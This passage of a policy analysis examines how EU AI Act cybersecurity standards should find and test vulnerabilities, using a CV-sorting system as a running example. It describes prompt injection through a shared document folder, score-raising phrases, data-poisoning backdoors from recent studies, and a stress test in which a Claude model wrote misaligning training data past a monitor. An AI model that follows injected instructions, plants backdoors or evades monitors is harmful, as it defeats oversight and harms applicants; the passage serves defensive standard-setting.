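A yearly search would catch whatever these miss. In the example, connecting the portal to the folder adds a new source of data, so the provider would search again straight away. With only a yearly search, strangers could have access to the folder for almost twelve months before anyone considered the risk.

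Some triggers depend on other people. The employer changed the portal setting, for example, and the provider will find out only if its contract or software requires the employer to report such changes.

### Threats, and how they connect to vulnerabilities

A threat is something somebody might do with a vulnerability. The draft deals with vulnerabilities first, whereas ETSI's standard starts with threats and has no separate step for identifying vulnerabilities. Under the ETSI standard, providers must analyse threats, and their threat modelling should cover attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference.

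Starting with vulnerabilities helps the provider record a weakness even if it can't yet think of anyone who would exploit it. Starting with threats can reveal weaknesses that a component-by-component search misses, particularly where an attacker combines several. The draft seems to allow for both, because clauses 7 and 8 each have a heading on links to the other. The provider should review the vulnerabilities again after listing the threats.

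The standard could list the types of people providers must consider as possible attackers, so that they don't think only of outside hackers. For the recruitment system, these are applicants, recruiters, the provider's own engineers, competitors, and anyone who could tamper with the purchased model before delivery. A catalogue of attacks also helps. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (2025), a thesis from Tartu, reviewed 45 sources and identified 13 classes of attack with 24 variants. It starts from the assets of a language-model system and maps threats, security requirements and countermeasures to them, much as the draft's headings suggest. A provider that followed it would at least not have to draw up its own list from scratch.

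Vulnerabilities, threats and measures rarely correspond one to one. In the document folder, the single vulnerability is that the model follows instructions it finds there. An HR employee who adds a file could exploit it, and so could an applicant whose portfolio arrives through the portal. Giving fewer employees editing rights makes the first attack less likely but doesn't affect the second. The provider's record should therefore link each measure to a specific pairing of vulnerability and threat. If it links the editing restriction only to "prompt injection", the applicant's attack will appear to be covered too.

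If every entry has an identifying number, an auditor can find most gaps by filtering a spreadsheet. Gaps include vulnerabilities with neither a measure nor a signed decision to accept them, and threats that nobody has compared with the list of vulnerabilities. A measure that is not linked to any other entry is either unnecessary or addresses a weakness that nobody recorded.

### Which risks matter

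According to the draft's introduction, the provider "can" take the vulnerabilities, threats and risks it finds into account in its general risk management. This wording allows the provider to act on its findings but does not require it to. Clause 9.3, whose heading covers risk acceptance and the link to risk control measures, may contain firmer wording.

The table shows the steps from vulnerability to record for five of the recruitment system's assets. All the figures are invented. Each risk is the probability that the attack succeeds within a year, multiplied by the number of people it would harm.

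| Asset | Vulnerability | Threat | Risk (illustrative) | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming CVs | An odd phrase raises the score | Applicants share the phrase online | 50% × 300 = 150 suitable people lose interviews | Phrases tried, with scores before and after |
| Document folder | The model follows instructions in reference documents | An applicant hides an instruction in a portfolio | 40% × 50 = 20 suitable people lose interviews | Test document, resulting ranking, portal settings |
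| Past applications | Nobody checks the hiring outcomes that employers report | An HR employee marks rejected friends as hired | 5% × 300 = 15 suitable people lose interviews | Source and date of each batch, and a sample compared with interview notes |
| Purchased model | The provider can't see how the seller trained it | Someone plants a phrase that always earns a top score | 1% × 1,000 = 10 suitable people lose interviews | Questions to the seller, its answers, searches for hidden phrases |
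| Fine-tuned model | Summaries can repeat passages from past applications | A recruiter draws out details about another employer's applicants | 10% × 20 = private details of 2 people leak | Requests tried and passages recovered |

Some of these estimates are much less certain than others. The 50% for the odd phrase is an informed guess, because applicants already share tips online, but the provider has no real basis for the 1% for the purchased model. If the true figure is 0.1%, the expected number of people harmed is one. If it is 5%, the expected number is 50, which is more than for the document folder. The record should therefore give a range and the reason for it, so that readers can see how uncertain each estimate is.

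The provider also needs a separate criterion for each kind of harm, because the leak of private details can't be measured on the same scale as the lost interviews. Counting the people affected would wrongly make a leak of two people's medical histories a tenth as important as 20 people missing an interview. The provider needs to set these criteria before it sees the results, because criteria set afterwards tend to end up just above whatever the search found.

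A named manager with the authority to delay a release should also decide which risks to accept, not the engineer who would have to fix the weakness. ETSI lets the organisations that run AI systems weigh the cost of controls against their "corporate risk tolerance". This is normal in business security, but it fits the AI Act poorly because most of the harm from the recruitment system falls on applicants, who have no say in how much risk the company tolerates.

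### What an auditor can inspect

Clause 12 has a heading for documenting each step, from circumstances to measures and testing, and another for the instructions for use. The German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft has the same structure. This structure seems sensible because an inspector can follow one weakness through all the records.

The draft risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines a "record" as a document that states results or provides evidence of activities, and "objective evidence" as data that support the existence or truth of something. By these definitions, a finished table like the one above is a record of results. The documents the provider planted, the model's actual answers, and notes on the attacks that failed would be evidence that the provider searched for weaknesses. Under the same draft, a procedure need not be documented, so if the search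 procedure is to be written down, the cybersecurity standard has to require that explicitly.

Each entry should give its date, its author and the exact version of the system. The provider should add corrections without deleting the earlier text. An auditor can then see whether the search came before the release or someone wrote it up after a complaint.

Employers need some of this information but not all of it. ETSI requires developers to tell the organisations running a system about threats they can't resolve, and these organisations must inform their users. For the recruitment system, the instructions for use should warn employers not to let the portal save files in the document folder. The instructions should leave out the unusual phrase that raises scores, because they go to every customer and would soon reach applicants.

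### Models and data from other firms

The purchased model is the asset the provider understands least, and the rest of the system depends on it. ETSI has the most concrete rules on using such models. It treats the provider as a "developer", a term that covers anyone who adapts a model, and the employer as a "system operator". Either must assess the AI-specific security risks before using an external component. Both must also re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use, so they can't rely only on the seller's figures.

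Re-running the seller's tests on the delivered copy can reveal that the file is not the version advertised. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, checks the same thing with less work, and ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for the components they pass on. But a matching hash shows only that the buyer has the file the seller released, so it would not reveal a phrase that someone planted before the release. The provider should also repeat the tests after fine-tuning, because further training can weaken protections that the seller built in.

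For the rest, the provider has to ask. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs for compliance. A standard could turn this into a fixed set of questions about the origin of the training data, the attacks the seller has tested, the weaknesses it knows of and how it will announce changes. If the seller won't answer, the provider should record the refusal as a weakness in its own right and compensate elsewhere, for example by having recruiters check a random sample of low-scoring CVs. It should not be able to write "supplier's responsibility" in the grid and move on. (ETSI asks system operators to justify, in documentation, any decision to use a poorly documented or poorly secured model.)

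A provider needs to record the origin of data it gets from others. ETSI requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends noting at least the source and the time of collection. People usually discover poisoning after training, if at all, and the developer then needs to know whether the bad data are in its training set. The 40,000 applications came privately from customers, so they are covered only by a weaker recommendation to document the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data. Yet private data can be just as easy to poison. If the provider knows which employer sent each batch and who marked the outcomes, it can remove one employee's false records without discarding the other employers' data.

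### Reports from outside

The provider's own staff will miss weaknesses that outsiders find. Applicants try thousands of phrasings a month, and a security researcher may try an attack that nobody at the firm has heard of. ETSI requires developers and system operators to publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a weakness. No heading in the cybersecurity draft mentions reports from outsiders, though clause 7 may list them as a source.

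Besides publishing an address for reports, a provider would need a disclosure policy that explicitly covers manipulated outputs, leaked training data and injected instructions, and that promises not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. Otherwise, an employee who knows ordinary software could receive a report that a certain phrase lifts any CV to the top, see no bug, and close the case as "model behaviour". This is a realistic outcome, given how few AI vendors in the 2025 survey explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

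Every outside report should enter the same register as the provider's own findings, with a date, a decision and a reason. An auditor can check this by submitting a harmless test report and looking for it in the register. Other EU rules govern how providers handle vulnerabilities after the sale, but for identification it is enough that a report leads to a new search, because if one phrase works as an attack, others probably do too.

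### Three other designs

The draft risk management standard focuses on harm to people. Its process for identifying risks begins with the system's intended purpose, then covers foreseeable misuse, the system's characteristics, and finally hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations. The process takes up about five pages, plus several pages of examples in an annex, while the cybersecurity draft has one page on vulnerabilities. The standard also has clauses on management's responsibilities and on collecting and reviewing information before and after the sale. Only this design traces the full chain from a hazard to a person being harmed. However, it has no visible step for listing assets or looking for technical weaknesses, so a provider following it would find that "qualified applicants lose interviews" but might miss the portal setting that makes this possible.

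EN 304 223 is the most usable today. It is finished, free to download and only 16 pages long, and it states who is mainly responsible for 12 of its 13 principles. Its disclosure policy, checks on purchased models and rules on informing customers have no visible counterpart in the two drafts. ETSI also tells developers to manage the risk from functions that a model has but the system doesn't need, such as image recognition in a system that reads only text. The standard's main weakness for the AI Act is that ETSI doesn't ask providers to assess harm to people's rights. Analysing threats is compulsory ("shall"), but covering data poisoning or membership inference in the threat modelling is only recommended ("should").

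The Joint Research Centre's 2023 guidance on Article 15 is based on the proposal for the Act and sets out principles rather than a procedure. It calls for a security risk assessment that starts with the whole system and its intended use, then works out what each component has to achieve. It also warns that some kinds of model may not be secure enough for high-risk use unless the rest of the system makes up for their weaknesses. In the example, a provider that can't stop its model from following instructions in documents would have to block untrusted documents or stop using the folder. The guidance doesn't specify who does the assessment or what they must record, so an auditor could not check a provider against it.

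The cybersecurity draft is the only one with a separate step for AI-specific vulnerabilities, a binding list of assets and a documentation heading for each step. The drafters could fill its single page on identification largely by borrowing ETSI's rules on outside components and reports, the risk management draft's clause on competence and its path to human harm, and the Joint Research Centre's principle that a weakness without a remedy may rule out a design.

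### Would this only produce paperwork?

A team could fill in all 55 combinations in an afternoon by writing "not applicable" in most of them. The draft does little to address this, with two to three pages on documentation and one on finding vulnerabilities. Since the provider assesses itself, no outsider has to read the result before the system is sold. Providers also have a reason to search less thoroughly, because a written list of known weaknesses could be used against them in a lawsuit or help an attacker.

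Much of this criticism is fair, and it would apply to a standard that asked only for completed forms. A standard should instead require records that are easy to produce after a real search and hard to fake, such as the attacks people tried, the outputs they got and the version they attacked. Faking these records is easier than it used to be, because a language model can write a convincing test log in seconds, so an assessor should repeat a few of the recorded attacks and check whether the results match. The provider could also have someone plant a known weakness, such as a batch of false hiring outcomes in a copy of the training data, without telling the team that does the search. If the team misses it, the process needs work, even if its records are in order.

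The standard should also state that a long list of findings does not by itself indicate non-compliance. Otherwise, a firm that found a dozen weaknesses will look worse than one that found none. Firms can restrict access to the list to guard against theft, but this doesn't prevent it from being used against them in a lawsuit.

A dishonest provider can still lie when a process is required. Without a required process, it doesn't need to lie, because it can truthfully report that it looked and found nothing. The process requires somebody to sign a statement that strangers cannot write to the document folder, and a market surveillance authority investigating an applicant's complaint can check that statement against the portal's settings in a few minutes.

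## How should testing look for vulnerabilities, and when has it looked enough?

The CV sorter's provider can use a grid of assets and attacks to decide where to look for vulnerabilities, but someone has to try an attack to learn whether it works.

Clause 11 of the draft standard covers this testing in about four pages, and CEN-CENELEC's contents page lists its headings. The clause starts with general requirements, "life cycle triggers" (events that call for a new test) and an overview of test types. It then covers poisoning resistance, adversarial, confidentiality, "model or algorithm exploitation", and composite and red-team testing, and ends with acceptance criteria.

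Most machine-learning teams already test their models, but for a purpose other than finding vulnerabilities. The drafters adopted the Act's definition of testing data, which is used to confirm a system's "expected performance" before sale. The CV sorter's provider runs past applications through the model and compares its rankings with recruiters' decisions. A security tester looks for inputs that make the system behave unexpectedly, and may find one within an hour even if the sorter is right 96% of the time on ordinary applications.

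### What each test looks for

In a poisoning resistance test, the provider adds known false records to a copy of the training data and trains a copy of the model on the altered data. It then checks whether its data screening flagged the records and, if not, how much the rankings changed. This measures how much tampering the system can withstand, but not whether somebody has already tampered with the real data. That is harder to find out because the tester doesn't know what to look for.

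Adversarial testing means altering inputs to see which alterations change the output when they shouldn't. The surgical system's provider would do this on recorded video, not during surgery. Adversarial testing has four sub-headings in the draft, more than any other kind of test. One of them is "Identification of relevant adversarial attacks", so the provider probably chooses the attacks and therefore how difficult the test is. An assessor should compare the chosen attacks with the provider's list of threats.

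For a confidentiality test, the tester might take 200 past applications, half of which were in the training data, and try to tell from the model's behaviour which ones had been. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers, so 150 would be a clear leak. A score of 104 is close to chance, but the tester could have reached it by being certain about eight applicants and guessing the other 192. The leak would then be complete for those eight people, so the provider should report the results for the most exposed individuals as well as the average.

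"Model or algorithm exploitation" is not a standard term, but judging by its place in the sequence, it covers the Act's "model flaws". For example, the provider could test whether the CV sorter favours long CVs by submitting pairs that differ only in length.

A red team is a group of people who play the attacker, usually with a goal and a free choice of method. The provider might ask its red team to get one unqualified applicant into the top 50. The team may ignore the model at first and notice that the application portal saves files in the document folder, which no test of the model alone would reveal. It is better to let the team try every route, including a stolen password, and sort the findings afterwards. Although the draft excludes conventional cybersecurity, real attackers combine conventional weaknesses with those specific to AI.

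Two kinds of attack, model poisoning and prompt injection, have no test heading of their own. Model poisoning has its own measures in clause 10, so the drafters may have put its tests under poisoning resistance. Prompt injection could fall under adversarial or red-team testing, and unless the text specifies which, a provider could leave it out of both.

The events that should prompt a new search for weaknesses, such as a new model, data source or permission, would also be suitable triggers for testing. Repeating every test each time would be expensive. A provider can instead save the attacks from past tests and rerun them automatically after every change. These reruns only check whether known vulnerabilities are still fixed, so the provider can bring back human testers for larger changes.

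### What does the attacker know?

The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on what the tester knows about the system. ETSI's 2024 report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* puts techniques that require "zero knowledge" in a separate group, meaning the tester can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the model. At the other extreme, the tester has the model file and can calculate which changes to an input would have the greatest effect.

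Real attackers on the CV sorter fall throughout this range. An applicant learns only whether they got an interview. A recruiter sees the scores and can submit as many invented CVs as the software permits, while one of the provider's engineers has access to the model itself. If the provider tested only attacks that use the applicant's knowledge, the system would appear most secure, but the provider would learn the least about its vulnerabilities.

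It makes sense to begin testing with full knowledge of the system. If a skilled tester who can see everything finds no way in, an outsider such as an applicant is unlikely to find one. If the tester succeeds, the provider can check whether an outsider could have done the same. The provider may spend money on weaknesses that no outsider could reach, but the system's details tend not to stay secret, because engineers change jobs and competitors copy models. If the model runs on another company's servers, the provider may only be able to test from outside, and it should record that limit with the result.

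The draft has a heading on attacker knowledge only under adversarial testing. Assumptions about attacker knowledge matter just as much for confidentiality tests, because an attacker who sees exact scores can infer far more than one who sees only a ranking.

### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose a tester attacks the CV sorter 300 times and never succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, but the usual formula for a margin of error gives a margin of zero when there are no successes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, give the standard substitute, the "rule of three": after n independent trials without a success, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper bound on the rate.

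Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, gives a short derivation. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 300 attempts, the bound is about 1% (more precisely, 0.99%). So if the true rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty.

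This gives less assurance than it seems to. After 30 failed attacks, the success rate could still be as high as about 10%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 failed attacks. A single success in 300 attempts raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the true rate is 1%, which the test doesn't rule out, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success may be all an applicant needs against the CV sorter.

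The rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a textbook extract. Security tests easily break the first condition, because 300 rewordings of one trick are closer to one trial than to 300. Attackers break the second, because they choose their inputs.

If an applicant could add any of a million phrases to a CV, and ten of them would send any CV to the top, a tester who tried 300 at random would have only a 0.3% chance of finding one of the ten. A clean result would correctly put the average success rate below the 1% bound, since the true rate is 0.001%. But if an applicant then found one of the ten and posted it online, everyone who copied it would succeed. The average over all phrases would stay the same, but it would no longer reflect how often applicants manipulate the employer's system.

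Random trials are still useful for estimating how often a problem occurs by accident, and for checking a defence against a known mix of attacks. To assess the risk from an attacker who searches for weaknesses, the provider should report who tried to break the system, for how long, with what knowledge, and how much effort their first success took. A finding that two specialists with the model file found nothing in ten days is more informative about a determined attacker than a result of 0 successes in 300 random trials.

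Whether testers have looked enough depends partly on how much they still find. One rough check is to have two teams work separately and compare their lists, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one is left. If only two are on both lists, the estimate is 60, and 40 have yet to be found. The calculation assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, which is never the case, so the true total is probably higher. A small overlap is still a good reason to keep testing.

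### What tests have missed

Recent experiments on training data help clarify how attacks get past reasonable checks. Earlier studies of poisoning during the initial training of language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

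The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears, in this case by producing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

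An ordinary performance test would probably miss such a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Spot checks of the data do little better. Someone who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one, assuming ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones.

The result also undermines pass marks that use percentages. If a standard allowed 0.1% of training data to come from unchecked sources, the CV sorter could have 40 unchecked records among its 40,000 applications. The largest model in the experiment could have about 155,000 unchecked documents, some 600 times as many as the attack needed.

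These findings have limits. Making a model produce gibberish is a crude goal for an attack, and in a related experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The figure of 250 comes from models trained from scratch, so it doesn't establish a safety threshold for a CV sorter. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

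Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 examples from a source with a hidden habit of answering in German. The examples contained no German and had no effect on their own. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained a certain name and to none of those without it.

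The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task with the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Clean examples show the task without the name, so the model can learn that the trait goes with the name. The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though less strongly. The share of misaligned answers (roughly, those that go against what the developer wants) rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the standing instructions that accompanied the poisoned examples, but under ordinary instructions it stayed about where it had been before any training. In a small image classifier, adding clean images raised the rate of triggered errors from 9.8% to 60.5%.

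Clarke and colleagues used small models and poisoned data they made themselves, and they cite earlier work in which clean data weakened a poison. The models' small size gives little reassurance, because a mid-sized firm might well fine-tune a model of that size. If the firm tested the applications from each of ten employers separately, every batch could pass and the combination could still contain a backdoor. The provider therefore needs to test the model trained on the whole mixture, and to include inputs with marks specific to one source, such as an employer's name or form layout. It should also test again after adding a large batch of new data, even if the data is clean.

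Screening the data first helps, but an attacker may learn to get past the screen. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded after enough attempts. The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Most attackers would have no copy of the screen to practise on, unless the provider uses a publicly available tool.

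These experiments show that testing can miss a working backdoor, so a standard that accepts clean test results as evidence has to specify how the testing is done. None of the experiments involved a high-risk system in use, so they don't show how often such attacks happen.

### Who should set the pass mark?

The drafters accept that no test can rule out every attack, and they state in one of the draft's principles that the document doesn't guarantee protection against all of them. A successful attack after the sale therefore doesn't by itself prove that the provider failed to follow the standard. Compliance depends on whether the system met the acceptance criteria, so it matters a good deal who writes them.

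Those criteria can only take up a paragraph or two, because their heading shares a page with five others in the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft. That is enough space to tell providers to set criteria, but hardly enough to set a pass mark for each attack and each type of system. The "objective criteria" that the drafters promise in the scope may be general, or they may be elsewhere in the text, for example under "Required outcomes" in clause 5.

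With a fixed maximum success rate for attacks, authorities could compare products, and providers could not choose a limit that their own product narrowly meets. But a limit alone is easy to satisfy. Suppose the standard required that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, and three out of 100 succeed against the CV sorter. If the provider adds 400 outdated attacks that all fail, the rate falls to three out of 500, or 0.6%, and the sorter passes without any change to the software. The limit is meaningful only if the standard also specifies the attacks, and then providers will train their systems to resist those attacks in particular.

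A single threshold also won't suit every system. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a kidney cancer classifier against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, and reported how often the attacks succeeded. The other trained a tuberculosis classifier on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and checked whether it still worked on American ones, with no attacker involved. A pass mark written for either study would be meaningless for the other. Tamponi and colleagues are discussing robustness, which researchers use to include resistance to attacks, but the argument applies equally to cybersecurity tests.

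They are just as critical of leaving everything to the provider. They argue that general standards for all kinds of AI leave too much room for arbitrary choices and can lead to superficial compliance. They propose a layered system instead. A general standard would set principles and terms, standards for each field would identify the relevant risks, and providers could contribute tests and benchmarks to a shared, regularly updated repository. The repository seems the most useful part for security, since new attacks appear much faster than CEN and CENELEC can revise a standard. It would need a somewhat independent editor, because providers would otherwise mostly contribute tests that their own systems pass.

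A requirement to test may demand very little. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into activities that an assessor can verify, and sorts them into tests and controls, such as procedures and records. For robustness to attacks, it lists only one activity, examining whether the provider conducts red teaming, and sets no minimum effort or pass mark. A firm whose staff spent one afternoon trying to fool the CV sorter could say that it does. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the mapping as exhaustive, and it would be unfair to treat it as a proposed standard, but an overworked assessor with a checklist would probably ask much the same question.

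The European technical specification series for biometric products, CEN/TS 18212, already offers a model for something in between. It combines tests that are the same for every application with "application profiles", which set out which tests apply, with what parameters, and what counts as a pass. A face recognition product for border control could then face a stricter limit than one that unlocks an office door, even if both undergo the same test.

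Profiles of this kind would suit high-risk AI well. The cybersecurity standard could fix the method: the minimum effort, the attacker's assumed knowledge, separate results for each type of attack, and a rule that the provider writes down its criteria before the first test. A profile for recruitment software could then set the limits in terms of harm, such as how many suitable applicants may lose an interview before the provider has to change the product. Writing the profiles would take years, since Annex III alone covers eight areas. Until then, the provider has to set its own limits, but the standard would still fix the method.

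### When a test is out of reach

A provider that can't carry out a test may be able to use a justified alternative, which the draft allows when a technique is not "reasonably attainable". The drafters allow this because AI security techniques are still developing and aren't equally mature or available for every type of system.

The CV sorter's provider has a good case for using this allowance. It can't run a poisoning resistance test on the purchased language model, because only the seller has the original training data. It could spend more time attacking the finished model instead.

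Allowing alternative techniques could undercut the promise of objective criteria, depending on what the criteria measure. If they measure results, an alternative has to withstand the same attack as the technique it replaces, so the criterion still applies. If they merely require certain techniques, the provider's own justification replaces the criterion. A provider that uses an alternative the standard permits can presumably also claim that it still follows the standard, and so keep its presumption of conformity.

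"Reasonably attainable" could also refer to cost. A small firm might truthfully say that it can't afford ten days of red teaming, but that doesn't make the applicants its product rejects any safer. The drafters could limit the excuse to technical obstacles and missing access, and require the provider to test the alternative against the same attack and record the result. They could also give each justification an expiry date, because a technique that is infeasible in 2027 may be routine by 2029. For the purchased model, the justification could expire when the contract with the seller is due for renewal, since the provider can then ask for the seller's poisoning tests as a condition of signing.

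## Do other EU cybersecurity rules count towards the AI Act?

Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and certificates under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019 both count towards the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act, as does following the AI Act's own standards. Many high-risk systems run on general-purpose models, which have separate rules, but a model's compliance with those rules does not count towards the system's compliance with Article 15.

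### Which systems can use the CRA?

The CRA covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software sold in the EU. A CV sorter that employers install on their own computers is such a product, but one they use only through a website probably isn't, because the CRA covers remote services only where they support a function of a product. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of a cloud service for managing a smart lock. Many firms sell recruitment software purely as a web service, so they may not be able to use this route. The surgical system's provider can't use it, because the CRA excludes medical devices, which have their own law.

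For a product that falls under both laws, Article 12(1) of the CRA sets three conditions. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a high-risk system that meets all of them counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15:

- The product has the properties listed in Part I of Annex I, such as secure default settings, access controls and no known exploitable vulnerabilities.
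- The manufacturer's processes meet the vulnerability handling requirements in Part II of Annex I.
- The CRA declaration of conformity demonstrates "the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15".

Accuracy and robustness stay outside the rule, so the provider has to prove those separately.

The condition on the declaration is nearly circular, since a provider gets credit for Article 15 only by showing that it has reached the level Article 15 requires. It is also easy to overlook. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) omits it, summarising Article 12(1) as satisfied when the product complies with Parts I and II of Annex I, and concludes that the CRA gives technical content to the AI Act's open term "cybersecurity". Without this condition, a provider could get credit for Article 15 by meeting the CRA's general requirements, even if it ignored the attacks listed in Article 15(5).

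Recital 51 of the CRA supports the opposite reading. It states that the manufacturer's risk assessment should take into account "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks" and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. Recital 77 of the AI Act contains a matching passage. Jugel's *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a slide deck from the Commission's AI Office, similarly describes the CRA as setting horizontal rules for all digital products and the AI Act as setting the AI-specific ones. On this reading, the provider must look for the same weaknesses as before and only files the results under a different law. This seems the better reading, though recitals only guide interpretation and no court has ruled on the point.

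It is less clear how a declaration can "demonstrate" anything. Annex V of the CRA requires it to include details such as the product, the manufacturer, the standards applied and any notified body, but no evidence. The evidence, including the risk assessment and test reports, must go in the technical documentation. Once the AI cybersecurity standard exists, the easiest way to support the declaration will probably be to list that standard in it. A provider that chose the CRA to avoid the AI standard could therefore end up using that standard anyway.

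The 2026 amendment copied the rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3) without changing its substance. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the recitals that they wanted to make the link between the two laws more visible and that it "should not be affected". The new paragraph has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. It has little practical use yet because Article 15 starts to apply to the CV sorter on 2 December 2027, and the CRA applies in full only from 11 December that year. A provider that launches a new product in the nine days between those dates probably can't use this route.

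### Who checks the result?

Under Article 12(2) of the CRA, the AI Act's assessment procedure covers both laws. The CV sorter's provider therefore assesses its own compliance, and no third party has to check whether the declaration is correct about Article 15.

Products that the CRA classes as "important" or "critical", such as firewalls, smartcards and biometric readers, are an exception. Even if the AI Act would let the maker of such a product assess itself, the CRA's stricter procedures may still apply to the cybersecurity part, so a company that makes a biometric reader might need an outside assessor. But that assessor would check the CRA's essential requirements, which don't mention training data or models, and only Recital 51 would give them a reason to ask about poisoning.

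### Would the CRA make anyone look?

Part II of the CRA's Annex I first requires manufacturers to "identify and document vulnerabilities and components". Article 15 of the AI Act has no such duty, and the CRA's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a model's susceptibility to odd inputs. So for installed software, the CRA makes the search for vulnerabilities a legal requirement, while the AI Act leaves it to standards. But the CRA doesn't specify how to search, and its product requirements were plainly written for ordinary software. The table compares those requirements with the attacks in Article 15(5).

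| Attack or weakness | Closest CRA rule | Would the rule prompt a search? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Protect the integrity of data that the product stores or processes | Partly; attackers usually poison training data before the product exists |
| Model poisoning | Due diligence on components from other firms | Yes, if the provider treats a purchased model as a component |
| Adversarial examples | Limit attack surfaces | Hardly; a CV sorter has to accept CVs from strangers |
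| Confidentiality attacks | Protect the confidentiality of data, for example by encryption | Partly; encryption doesn't stop a model from revealing what it has learned |
| Model flaws | Sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities | Not by itself; the rule concerns flaws already known |

The CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to AI. The CRA calls a vulnerability exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. Testers can fool almost any model, so on a strict reading hardly any product containing one could go on sale. However, the CRA imposes its product requirements only "where applicable" and on the basis of the risk assessment. Under recital 55, a manufacturer that can't apply a requirement must justify this and address the risk by other means, such as limiting the product to trusted environments or warning users.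 The CV sorter's provider could, for example, forbid employers to connect the document folder to anything that applicants can write to.

The word "known" also favours a firm that ran only a standard scan over one that searched properly and documented what it couldn't fix. The CRA can deal with the careless firm better than Article 15 can, because Part II also requires "effective and regular tests and reviews". An authority could argue that a scan that can't examine the model is not an effective test.

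The CRA is also more specific than the AI Act about how long these duties last. The manufacturer must set a support period based on how long people are likely to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. If the provider sells its last copy of the CV sorter in 2030 and expects employers to use it for five years, it must handle vulnerabilities until 2035.

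The CRA leaves a gap even when the manufacturer is diligent. Its risk assessment must consider the health and safety of "users", and the users of a CV sorter are recruiters. The only basis for considering applicants is the mention of fundamental rights in recital 51.

### Handling a flaw that nobody can patch

A draft standard, prEN 40000-1-3, sets out how to meet the duties in Part II. It comes from JTC 13, the committee of CEN and CENELEC on cybersecurity and data protection, and not from the AI committee. The sample in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* shows a process with six phases:

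1. In preparation, the manufacturer writes its policies and lists the product's software and hardware components.
2. In receipt, it takes in reports, monitors other sources and runs regular tests.
3. In verification, it checks whether a reported vulnerability is real and how serious it is.
4. In remediation, it develops and tests a fix or mitigation.
5. In release, it distributes the update with information for users.
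6. After release, it monitors whether the fix works and applies any lessons.

The draft builds on two international standards, ISO/IEC 30111 on handling vulnerabilities and ISO/IEC 29147 on disclosing them, and turns some of their recommendations into requirements. Its 37 pages go into much more detail than the AI draft's single page on identifying vulnerabilities. But none of its headings mentions models or training data.

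Suppose the CV sorter gives a top score to any CV that contains one particular odd phrase. The flaw is spread across the model's weights, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The table shows how the CRA's duties would work in this case.

| Duty | Effect on the odd phrase | Does it suit the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | Can show which versions contain the model, but not what the model has learned | Partly |
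| Regular tests and reviews | Can find the phrase and check whether a retrained model still reacts to it | Yes |
| Remediation without delay | Retraining is slow and may create new odd phrases | Partly |
| Security updates separate from new functions | A retrained model can change every applicant's score | No |
| Publishing details of fixed vulnerabilities | Starts only once there is an update, and may teach applicants the trick | Poorly |
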